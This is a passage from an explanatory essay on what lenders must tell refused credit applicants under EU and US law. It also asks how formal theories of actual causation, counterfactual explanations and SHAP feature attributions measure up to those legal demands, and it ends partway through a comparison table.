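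CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the account.

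There was good reason to want a check because, according to the Vienna court, there were clear signs that the company's information was false. It showed CK to have very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The company was apparently not explaining the decision that led to CK being refused the contract.

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The Court's reasoning is close to premise 1. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and they can't do so properly unless they understand "the reasons which led to that decision".

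The Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, says that describing the effect of different data is a good method and links it to research on counterfactual explanations.

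Taken as a whole, the judgment requires the company to give causes inside the system. The words "actually applied" rule out an account that merely fits the outcome. A lender that told B about the high refusal rate in the postcode would be describing something it had not applied. But the company doesn't have to say why CK's circumstances were as they were, so the judgment doesn't support the strong version. By saying that counterfactuals "could be appropriate", the court recommends them but doesn't require them.

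It is also unclear how specific the explanation must be. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that an Amsterdam appeal court had required only the aggregate weights a system gives each factor across all cases. In the lending example, removing every missed payment would cut refusals from 600 to 200, while removing all high credit use would cut them only to 500. An applicant refused for high credit use alone would learn that missed payments matter most, which is true of the model but doesn't explain that refusal. The Court of Justice says the right covers the result as well as the mechanism, so aggregate weights are probably not enough now.

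### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organization using an AI system. These must cover the system's "role" in how the organization reached its decision and the decision's "main elements". One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess.

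The right applies to decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules, the right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

Annex III includes credit scoring, but B may still be unable to use Article 86, because that article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the relevant rule for credit is Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It entitles consumers to a clear explanation of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including the logic of the processing and its effects on the decision. Article 86 may therefore matter more to a rejected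 job applicant than to B.

Its starting date is hard to determine. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, writes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the requirements that moved are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

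Article 86 is in Chapter IX and, read literally, may have kept the August 2026 date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Organizations will probably treat December 2027 as the date when the right takes practical effect, though someone could argue for August 2026.

The request for the system's "role" is about how its output affected the decision. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's output and then refuses B. If the officer would have refused B anyway, the output made no difference. Testing the model would not reveal this, because it depends on how the officer uses the output. The phrase "main elements of the decision" is vaguer. It could mean the factors that produced the decision, or just the considerations that an organization lists in support of it.

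Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, define an explanation as an answer to a question that helps someone understand, and say that legal explanations may go beyond purely causal accounts. They still include faithfulness among the properties that the Act may require, meaning that an explanation should name the features that truly influenced the output. They rated ten technical methods on such properties and matched the ratings to the Act's duties. They based the ratings on their own judgment, revising a first draft by ChatGPT, and warn that a high score doesn't prove that a method complies with the law.

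### Refusing credit in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current systems existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But if the lender used a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system actually scored, and it can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason even if the applicant won't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan.

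So the law does require causes inside the model, but only in a minimal form. The lender could not give B's postcode as a reason, because the rule doesn't use it. It would have to give the missed payment, but it wouldn't have to say that B would have received the loan without it. This format works fairly well for A, because the lender would list both the missed payment and the high credit use, which is accurate even though removing only one of them would not have changed the decision.

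Under the commentary, lenders may choose among methods for picking the principal reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. Where the total score is a simple sum, each shortfall is also the number of points the applicant would gain by matching that average. The shortfall therefore describes the effect of an intervention on the model, but it doesn't show whether the extra points would have been enough to pass.

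The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules against many lenders, issued two circulars about AI and similar technology. In 2022 it said that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest item on a sample form if that wasn't the actual reason. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and remains in force.

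### Can technical explanations meet these demands?

Several papers from 2026 argue that the usual technical explanations won't give people what these laws promise. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the most exact version of this argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish recourse, where a person accepts a decision and wants to know how to get a better one, from contestation, where the person thinks the decision was wrong. Researchers developed counterfactual explanations largely for recourse.

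They judge a lender by its own standards. The lender wants to refuse people whose chance of repaying, given the true facts about them, is below some threshold. Its model can only estimate that chance, and the data it uses may be wrong.

Suppose a lender's model refuses someone a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved them with €10 more income. The refusal looks arbitrary, because two such similar people should normally get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if these two should, the model is making a mistake about this applicant or someone similar. But the mistake might be approving the slightly richer person, so the explanation doesn't give the lender sufficient reason to reverse the refusal. They prove similar limits for two other popular explanation methods.

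They then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** A lender could have trained many models that perform about equally well but differ in arbitrary choices, such as a random starting point. If seven out of ten refuse B and three approve, the chance that a randomly chosen one is wrong about B is at least about 30 percent, whichever decision is correct.
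- **Incorrect data.** If a clerk recorded B's missed payment by mistake, and the model approves the corrected file, the lender has no good reason to stand by the refusal.
- **Relevant facts that the model never considered.** B might be able to show that the payment was late because of a problem that has since been resolved.

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to this evidence, including a chance to try different inputs in the model. They admit that providing it could be expensive for lenders and might expose proprietary information.

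Causes still matter. If B learns that the missed payment was decisive, B knows which entry to check, and running the corrected file shows that the error mattered. To challenge the decision, B needs both this causal statement and proof of having paid on time. For ethical objections such as discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside, the causal statement can be enough on its own. If changing only the race in someone's file reverses the decision, that person can object without proving that they would have repaid the loan.

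*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It examines the ways a decision can go wrong and which of them a counterfactual explanation would reveal. It is pessimistic, because the information people need is often too complex or isn't something a counterfactual can convey.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) imagines an applicant who is told that her credit history is too short and her debts are too high for her income. She has an explanation but no way to check her data, test changes or compare her treatment with other people's. The paper also surveys 168 legal cases in 19 jurisdictions. In all six cases about the liability of online platforms, the algorithm was fully scrutinized, but the claim failed on points of legal doctrine. Six cases are too few to generalize from, but they illustrate that knowing how an algorithm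 works doesn't help someone who has no legal claim.

Some evidence suggests that lawyers find the technical methods hard to assess. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several technical explanations of automated decisions. The scholars' reactions ranged from scepticism to optimism, and the researchers couldn't say that any one method complied with the GDPR. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* treats explainable AI as legally necessary for contesting decisions, but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

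Górski goes further and argues that technical explanation is the wrong goal for consumers. He thinks giving a refused applicant a set of weights creates a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies on paper without telling the person anything useful. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to describe the firing neurons or wandering thoughts that preceded the verdict. Górski thinks a bank should likewise give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them to the decision.

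This is a good objection to formulas and weights, and the Court of Justice also considers a bare formula inadequate, but it is a weaker objection to causes. One of Górski's own complaints is that technical explanations do not "map directly to causality", which suggests that they aren't causal enough. A bank could also write a persuasive justification for a refusal that its system had made on other grounds. CK received information that didn't match her actual assessment, and a better-written version would have been harder to challenge. An appeal court can at least test a judge's reasons against the evidence and the law, but nobody can test a bank's reasons without knowing what its system did.

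Some legal writers trace the difficulty to machine learning itself. Engelfriet's *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that legal explanations presuppose both "causal intelligibility and normative justification", which most modern systems cannot meaningfully provide. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) lists "correlation-based logic" among the barriers to understanding automated decisions.

These criticisms are easier to assess if we separate the cause of a decision from the reason for the rule behind it. A lender's model may have learned from past data that people who miss payments often default. This correlation may not hold for B, but the missed payment still caused the model to refuse B. Rerunning the model without the missed payment in B's file can show that it caused the refusal, but not whether it is a good reason to think that B won't repay.

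## How is the cause of a single decision defined?

Under the but-for test, the missed payment clearly caused B's refusal, because the model approves B's file when the missed payment is removed.

The but-for test identifies no cause for A's refusal, because the missed payment and the high credit use were each enough for a refusal. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A lender that relied only on this test could tell A that neither fact caused the refusal, and could tell an applicant with ten separate grounds for refusal that none of them was a cause.

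The test also fails when one potential cause produces the effect before another can. Halpern (2015) borrows a well-known example from the philosophers Paul and Hall in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although most people would say she broke the bottle.

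### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 that was meant to handle such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. In the 2015 version, let X stand for one or more variables in a structural causal model and x for the values they actually had. Then X = x is an actual cause of a refusal (R = 1) if it meets three conditions:

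- AC1: X = x and R = 1 both actually hold.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that do(X = x′, W = w) gives R = 0. W may be empty.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller set of its variables meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that the investigator may also hold other variables at their actual values while changing X. AC3 excludes unnecessary conditions from a cause. Without it, "missing a payment and living in the postcode" would be a cause of B's refusal.

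For A, the definition works out like this:

- M alone fails AC2. The model still refuses under do(M = 0), and holding U or P at 1 doesn't help.
- U alone fails for the same reason.
- M and U together pass. The model approves under do(M = 0, U = 0), and neither variable would have been enough by itself.
- M, U and P together meet AC2 but fail AC3, because P is unnecessary.

So the pair "M = 1 and U = 1" is the cause of A's refusal, and each half is part of a cause. The postcode is neither a cause nor part of one.

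Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, M and U are each a cause. Those versions let the investigator set W to values it did not actually have, as long as the outcome still occurs when X keeps its actual value. To test M, the investigator sets U to 0. The model then refuses if M is 1 and approves if M is 0, so M is a cause. The same reasoning applies to U.

This extra freedom led to some odd results. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man kills a prisoner with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version fixed this case, but other counterexamples followed. The 2015 version doesn't let an investigator assume shots that were never fired.

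The choice of version affects what A learns. A more lenient lender might refuse only people who have both a missed payment and high credit use. It would also refuse A, but would approve A if either fact were removed. Under the earlier versions, both lenders could truthfully tell A that the missed payment and the high credit use were each a cause. Under the 2015 version, A's refusal has two causes at the lenient lender and one cause with two parts at the original lender. Halpern counts this distinction in favour of the new version, but says that calling each factor a cause is arguably a merit of the old ones.

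In practice people blur the distinction between a cause and part of a cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), for example, uses the 2015 version but counts part of a cause as a cause. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under both earlier versions, so the convention is safe in that respect. But a lender that adopts it has to say separately whether one change would be enough to change the decision.

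The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, used in law, reaches a similar answer. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. A's missed payment and high credit use were each sufficient alone, so both count as causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, shows that a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time in all the examples he and Pearl had considered.

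### The choice of variables

To show that Suzy broke the bottle, the model must include variables for whether each rock hit it. Billy's rock did not hit it. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not, because there are no actual facts the investigator could hold fixed that would make the bottle's breaking depend on it. If the model had variables only for the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy would be as interchangeable as M and U.

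The same trick works on A's refusal. Suppose the lender's program checks payment history first, and looks at credit use only if it finds no missed payment. Add a variable V for "refused at the second check":

- V = 1 if M = 0 and U = 1; otherwise V = 0
- R = 1 if M = 1 or V = 1; otherwise R = 0

This program makes the same decision as the original rule on every possible file. For A, V is 0 because the program never reached the second check. If the investigator holds V at 0 and sets M to 0, the model approves. M is now the whole cause of the refusal, and U is not part of it.

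Halpern discusses a forest fire with this structure and considers the result desirable, since the variables show which details the person asking cares about. But the lender, not A, normally chooses the variables. A lender could use the order of its checks to tell A that only the missed payment mattered. If A then had the missed payment removed from the file, the lender would still refuse A for high credit use. A wants to know how the contents of the file determined the decision, so the equations with just M, U, P and R are the right ones here.

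Even when the variables are settled, the equations may not be enough to identify the cause. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it. The victim survives. The absence of poison was enough for survival and so was the antidote, just as M and U were each enough for A's refusal. But most people wouldn't say that the antidote caused the survival. Cases like this led Halpern to add a theory of what is normal to the definition. The definition then fits people's judgments better, but a lender and an applicant can also disagree about what is normal.

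### How much did each factor count?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each factor a degree of responsibility for an outcome instead of only classifying it as a cause or not. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. It is 0 if the factor isn't a cause.

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each has degree 1. For B, the missed payment has degree 1. For A, one other fact has to change before either M or U is decisive, so each has degree 1/2. The postcode has degree 0 in both cases.

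The 11 voters' degrees of 1/6 each add up to more than 1, so degrees of responsibility aren't shares of the outcome. The degree for one ground of refusal also shrinks as other sufficient grounds are added. If a lender refused someone on ten grounds, each sufficient on its own, and one of them was the applicant's race, race would have a degree of only 1/10, though the other nine grounds wouldn't make the lender's conduct any less wrong. Chockler and Halpern say that their measure isn't meant to capture moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and on what else someone could have done.

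They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect an action to have, given what the agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They suggest that for legal purposes, what someone should have known may matter more than what the person did know.

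Both measures are useful when contributions differ in size. In Halpern's example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If 50 kilograms were enough to kill them, the companies are in the same position as A's two factors. If it took 80, the company that dumped 100 is a but-for cause and the other isn't a cause under the 2015 version, although it would typically count as a contributing cause in law. Halpern suggests using degrees of blame here. A credit score that adds up penalty points would raise the same difficulty.

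There is some evidence that the measure matches how people think. Miller reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgments better than a simple counterfactual test did. However, people in these experiments were judging teammates, not entries in a loan file.

### What the listener already knows

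An accurate list of causes can contain nothing new to the person who reads it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. An explanation of his cancer needs to include whichever part the listener doesn't already know, either his job or how asbestos is connected to cancer.

They represent a listener's knowledge as a set K of situations that the listener thinks possible. X = x explains an outcome to that listener if:

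- EX1: The outcome occurs in every situation in K.
- EX2: In every situation in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of the outcome, possibly with some padding.
- EX3: X is minimal, which removes the padding.
- EX4: X = x is true in some of the situations in K and false in others, so that the listener learns something.

Halpern and Pearl wrote this with an earlier version of their definition of cause, so M and U are separate causes. Suppose A knows the lender's rule but not whether the file shows a missed payment, high credit use, or both. "You missed a payment" is then a full explanation, and so is "your credit use was high". If A remembers the missed payment, only the credit use explains the refusal. If A knows about both, nothing in the file explains it. In a more general version, for listeners who don't know the model, the explanation can include part of it, such as the rule that either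 fact is enough.

This basic definition doesn't require an explanation to be true. If B knew the rule but not the file's contents, "your credit use was high" would meet all four conditions, even though B's credit use was low. Halpern and Pearl point out that a truth requirement is easy to add, and anyone holding a lender to account would need one. To use the definition, the lender would also have to guess what each applicant knows. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) avoids that problem by defining an explanation for one situation at a time.

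Halpern later changed the definition of explanation so that, roughly, an explanation must guarantee the outcome whatever else is true and must contain part of an actual cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) illustrates this with an election in which a candidate needs one vote from three voters to win. Any single vote for the candidate explains the win. Under a rival definition used by Mothilal and colleagues, only all three votes together would explain it, which Chockler and Halpern find counterintuitive. They also note that the label "cat" on a picture may have several good explanations, such as the ears and nose or the tail and hind paws.

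One explanation out of several may be fine for a picture of a cat, but it isn't enough for A. If the lender mentions only the high credit use, A may pay off the debt, reapply and be refused again.

### Why A and not C?

A might also compare the refusal with the decision for C, an applicant with no missed payment and low credit use, whom the model approved. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Miller uses the 2015 definition to give formal answers to what he calls counterfactual and bi-factual questions. A counterfactual question, such as "Why did the lender refuse A rather than approve A?", contrasts the decision with one that didn't happen. A bi-factual question, such as "Why did the lender refuse A but approve C?", contrasts two decisions that did happen.

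For the question about A and C, the answer is a pair: some values from A's file and the corresponding values from C's. The pair has to meet four conditions:

- The values from A's file are a cause of A's refusal, or part of one.
- The values from C's file are a cause of C's approval, or part of one.
- The two sets of values have nothing in common.
- No larger set of variables meets the first three conditions.

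M = 1 is part of the cause of A's refusal. M = 0 is a cause of C's approval, because the model would have refused C if C had missed a payment. So the first answer is "A missed a payment and C did not". The same reasoning gives a second answer, "A has high credit use and C does not". If C lives outside the postcode, their addresses differ too, but P didn't cause either decision, so it isn't part of the answer.

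Miller proves that changing all the facts cited in an answer together changes the decision. If A's file had C's values for both M and U, the model would approve A, and if C's file had A's values for both, it would refuse C. Either of A's values alone would have been enough to get C refused, but A needed both changed to be approved.

The question "Why refuse A rather than approve A?" has the same two answers, except that the lender has to construct an approved version of A's file instead of using C's real file. Miller's general version also covers changes to the model itself, such as a new lending rule.

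Miller complains that many systems answer such questions with two complete explanations, one for each outcome, and leave the listener to work out the difference. A would get full descriptions of both A's file and C's, including their postcodes.

All this concerns causes inside the model. In Miller's example of the arthropod program, having eight legs causes the program to call an animal a spider, though it doesn't make the animal a spider.

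### The smallest change that would have helped

Lenders may not want to publish a causal model of their software. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people only what would have led to a different result. In its example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have been enough.

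They find it by solving an optimisation problem. Let x be the applicant's file, f the model, y′ the output the applicant wanted and x′ an altered file. The computer looks for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output y′, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The computer raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′.

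For d, they suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, measured by its median absolute deviation, and adding up the results. This makes changes to incomes and exam scores comparable, and it favours altering only a few inputs. It doesn't work for the lending example because four in five applicants have low credit use, so the median absolute deviation of U is zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Counting the changed inputs is a simple alternative.

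With 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, y′ is 0. The results for A are:

| Change to A's file | Model's output | Value to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | λ |
| M to 0 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| U to 0 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| M and U to 0 | 0 | 2 |
| M, U and P to 0 | 0 | 3 |

Once λ is above 2, the best choice for A is to change both M and U. For B, changing M alone gives a value of 1, which is the minimum once λ is above 1. So A is told "you would have received the loan without the missed payment and with lower credit use", and B is told "you would have received the loan without the missed payment".

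These answers are unique, but often several changes are equally small. Suppose another lender refuses anyone from the postcode who has missed a payment. It would refuse B, and changing either the missed payment or the postcode would reverse the decision. The lender could tell B about the missed payment without mentioning the postcode, and its explanation would still be true and as short as possible. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. They also warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged doesn't show that the characteristic was irrelevant.

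The measure of distance also affects the answer. In one example, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The counterfactual for each student was the closest set of inputs that would have given an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. When the distance measure ignored the different scales of the inputs, the counterfactual was a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. After rescaling, it was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of about 33. For Black students, the counterfactuals changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

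For images, the same kind of search can find almost invisible changes that make a classifier give the picture a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for images.

Their search is fast even for large networks because it uses the same kind of optimiser used to train them. It can get stuck on a change that is smaller than similar ones but not the smallest overall, so they run it from several random starting points.

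Finding every cause is much harder. Halpern proves that, in general, deciding whether a single value is an actual cause is NP-complete under the 2015 version, so no known method is quick in every case. It is harder still under the earlier versions. The lending rule has only seven combinations of inputs to try changing, but a model with 50 yes/no inputs has more than a million billion. Chockler and Halpern note that tools for explaining image classifiers therefore rank the pixels and build an approximate explanation from the highest-ranked ones.

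### When can someone act on an explanation?

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) asks when an explanation is a safe guide to action. His example is a bank that grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. The applicant's savings equal an initial deposit plus 30 percent of their income.

A sufficient explanation gives values that guarantee a result. Savings of 45,001 guarantee the loan, whatever the income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 also lead to approval, because they produce savings of 40,000. But an applicant who hears that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. Beckers therefore wants explanations to include the other variables that people must not change.

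A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different result, and it needs the same kind of warning. Suppose the bank refuses someone with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. If their savings stayed the same, they would need an income of just over 100,000 to be approved. But their savings rise with their income, so an income of just over 85,000 would be enough, provided they don't spend the extra savings.

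Sufficient explanations suit people who want to be sure of a result, while counterfactual explanations suit those who want to change one they already have. Beckers places actual causes in between. Suppose a loan applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 is approved. The savings would have secured the loan at any income, so no counterfactual explanation mentions income alone. But the income was also enough without the savings, and an income of 200,000 would not have been, so earning 250,000 rather than 200,000 is an actual cause of the approval. This tells the applicant that they can spend the savings and still qualify, but not if they also take a job that pays 200,000.

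A needs both kinds of explanation. A's missed payment is a sufficient explanation of the refusal, so no other change will help A while it stays on file. A can learn from the counterfactual explanation which two changes together would have prevented the refusal. M and U are each an actual cause under Beckers's definition and under the earlier Halpern-Pearl definitions.

Beckers proves that many of these distinctions disappear if changing one input never affects another. Entries in a loan file meet this condition, but the applicant's actual circumstances do not, since a new job can change both income and savings.

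The simple test that Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe for race can also fail because of steps inside the decision process. In another of Beckers's examples, an employer hires an applicant only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy rejects everyone who is religious and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. The employer turns down a religious applicant. An auditor who changes only the applicant's religion and reruns the process gets another rejection, this time from Cindy, and could conclude that religion made no difference. But if the auditor changes the applicant's religion and holds Cindy's actual verdict fixed, the applicant is hired. Religion was an actual cause of the rejection, and the simple test would have missed it.

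### What should the lender tell A?

The lender could write:

> Your file shows a missed payment and high credit use. Either one is enough for our model to refuse a loan. The model would have approved your application if your file had shown neither. Your postcode did not affect the result.

The first sentence gives the cause under the 2015 definition and lets A check the entries. If the missed payment is a clerk's mistake, correcting it won't get A this loan, but it will leave A with only one other problem. The list of principal reasons that American law requires could consist of the first sentence alone.

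Of these sentences, a list of causes is most likely to leave out the second. Without it, A might reduce the credit use and apply again without success. The third sentence is the counterfactual explanation, and the fourth adds something that a counterfactual explanation can't establish by itself.

The lender can check all four sentences by running its model on eight files, one for each combination of M, U and P. A lender whose model has 50 inputs can't try every combination, so it should say which changes it tested before telling anyone that a factor made no difference.

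## Do feature-importance scores report causes?

Many developers use feature attribution instead of testing every combination of changes to an applicant's file. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. One of the most widely used tools for this is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. A lender using SHAP might tell B "missed payment: 0.5, postcode: 0". Whether those numbers describe causes depends on how the software calculated them and on what B takes them to mean.

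### Dividing up a refusal

SHAP adapts a method that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, each can be credited with the change in the payoff when they join. This credit depends on the order in which they join, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

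Let n be the number of features, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With just M and P there are two orders, so

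φ_M = ½ [v(M) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(M and P) − v(P)]

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that only this way of dividing the total meets. Features that always contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never adds anything gets zero, and when two games are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate games.

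### What does it mean to leave a feature out?

A model that expects both M and P can't run on P alone. To calculate v(P), the software has to fill in the missing entry with values from other applicants and average the outputs. There are two common ways to do this:

- The **conditional** version uses only applicants who share the known values. In symbols, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where f is the model, X is a random applicant's file and x is the file to be explained.
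- The **interventional** version sets the known features to this applicant's values and draws the others from all applicants, whether or not they share those values. Here v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

To see the difference for B, suppose that half of the applicants with low credit use have M = P = 1 and the other half have M = P = 0. For these applicants, the model's output equals M, and its average is 1/2.

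| What is known about B | Conditional average | Interventional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| M = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| M = 1 and P = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional scores are

- φ_M = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4
- φ_P = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 1/4

and the interventional scores are

- φ_M = ½ (1 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1/2) = 1/2
- φ_P = ½ (1/2 − 1/2) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

So the conditional version gives half the credit for B's refusal to a postcode that the model never reads. The postcode can get some credit even when it doesn't match missed payments perfectly. In the lender's original records, the two match for 80 percent of people, and the conditional scores are 0.35 for M and 0.15 for P. The interventional scores are still 0.5 and 0.

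Janzing and colleagues get the same 1/4 and 0 for the input that their copying function ignores, and conclude that the interventional version is right. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the facts behind those inputs are related in the world. Seeing P = 1 in a file is evidence about M, but setting P to 1 is not. They show that the interventional average equals the expected output under do(X_S = x_S), and that calculating it requires no causal knowledge except that the inputs produce the output. They therefore use "cause" in the same narrow sense as the weak version of the thesis.

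They also tested both versions on linear models, where they took a feature's true contribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and the average. The interventional scores came closer to this, both on simulated data and on sensor readings from smartphones. But the interventional formula is meant to produce exactly that contribution for a linear model, so the experiment confirms the calculation without showing that this contribution is the right thing to measure.

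Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains that with two features, the conditional scores are the average of the scores under two opposite causal assumptions. If missed payments determined people's postcodes, M would get the full 1/2, and if postcodes determined missed payments, P would get it. Averaging gives each feature 1/4, although nothing in the data supports either assumption.

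It isn't always clear which version is being used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them by treating the features as independent, so their software calculated interventional ones. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes that version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says the conditional one has become standard. If a lender reports "SHAP values", B needs to know which version it used.

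### Files that nobody would submit

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They point out that some researchers want features the model doesn't read to receive credit, because this can expose proxies. Suppose a lender removes race from its inputs but relies on neighbourhood, which is closely correlated with race. Race would then have an interventional score of zero but a nonzero conditional score. An auditor concerned about the gap between 84 and 36 percent might prefer the conditional score.

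That score also depends on which features the auditor chooses to list. If the list contains only M, M gets 1/2. If it contains M and P, each gets 1/4, and if someone adds a telephone area code that always matches both, each of the three gets 1/6. A lender could make the missed payment look less important by listing more features that correlate with it. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different scores for this reason.

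The interventional version has a different problem because it runs the model on unrealistic files. To calculate the interventional average for P = 1, the software pairs B's postcode with a clean payment history, a combination that no applicant in the example has. Rozenfeld gives the example of people under 16 with driving licences. A model trained on real applicants has no such cases to learn from, so its output for them may be meaningless, yet that output still affects the score. A dishonest developer can use this to hide discrimination.

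How much this matters depends on the question. These four rules make the same decision about every actual applicant in the example, but they differ on files that never occur:

| The lender refuses if the applicant has… | Conditional scores (M, P) | Interventional scores (M, P) | B's result if M were "no" | B's result if P were "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | approve | refuse |
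| P | 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/2 | refuse | approve |
| both M and P | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | approve | approve |
| M or P | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | refuse | refuse |

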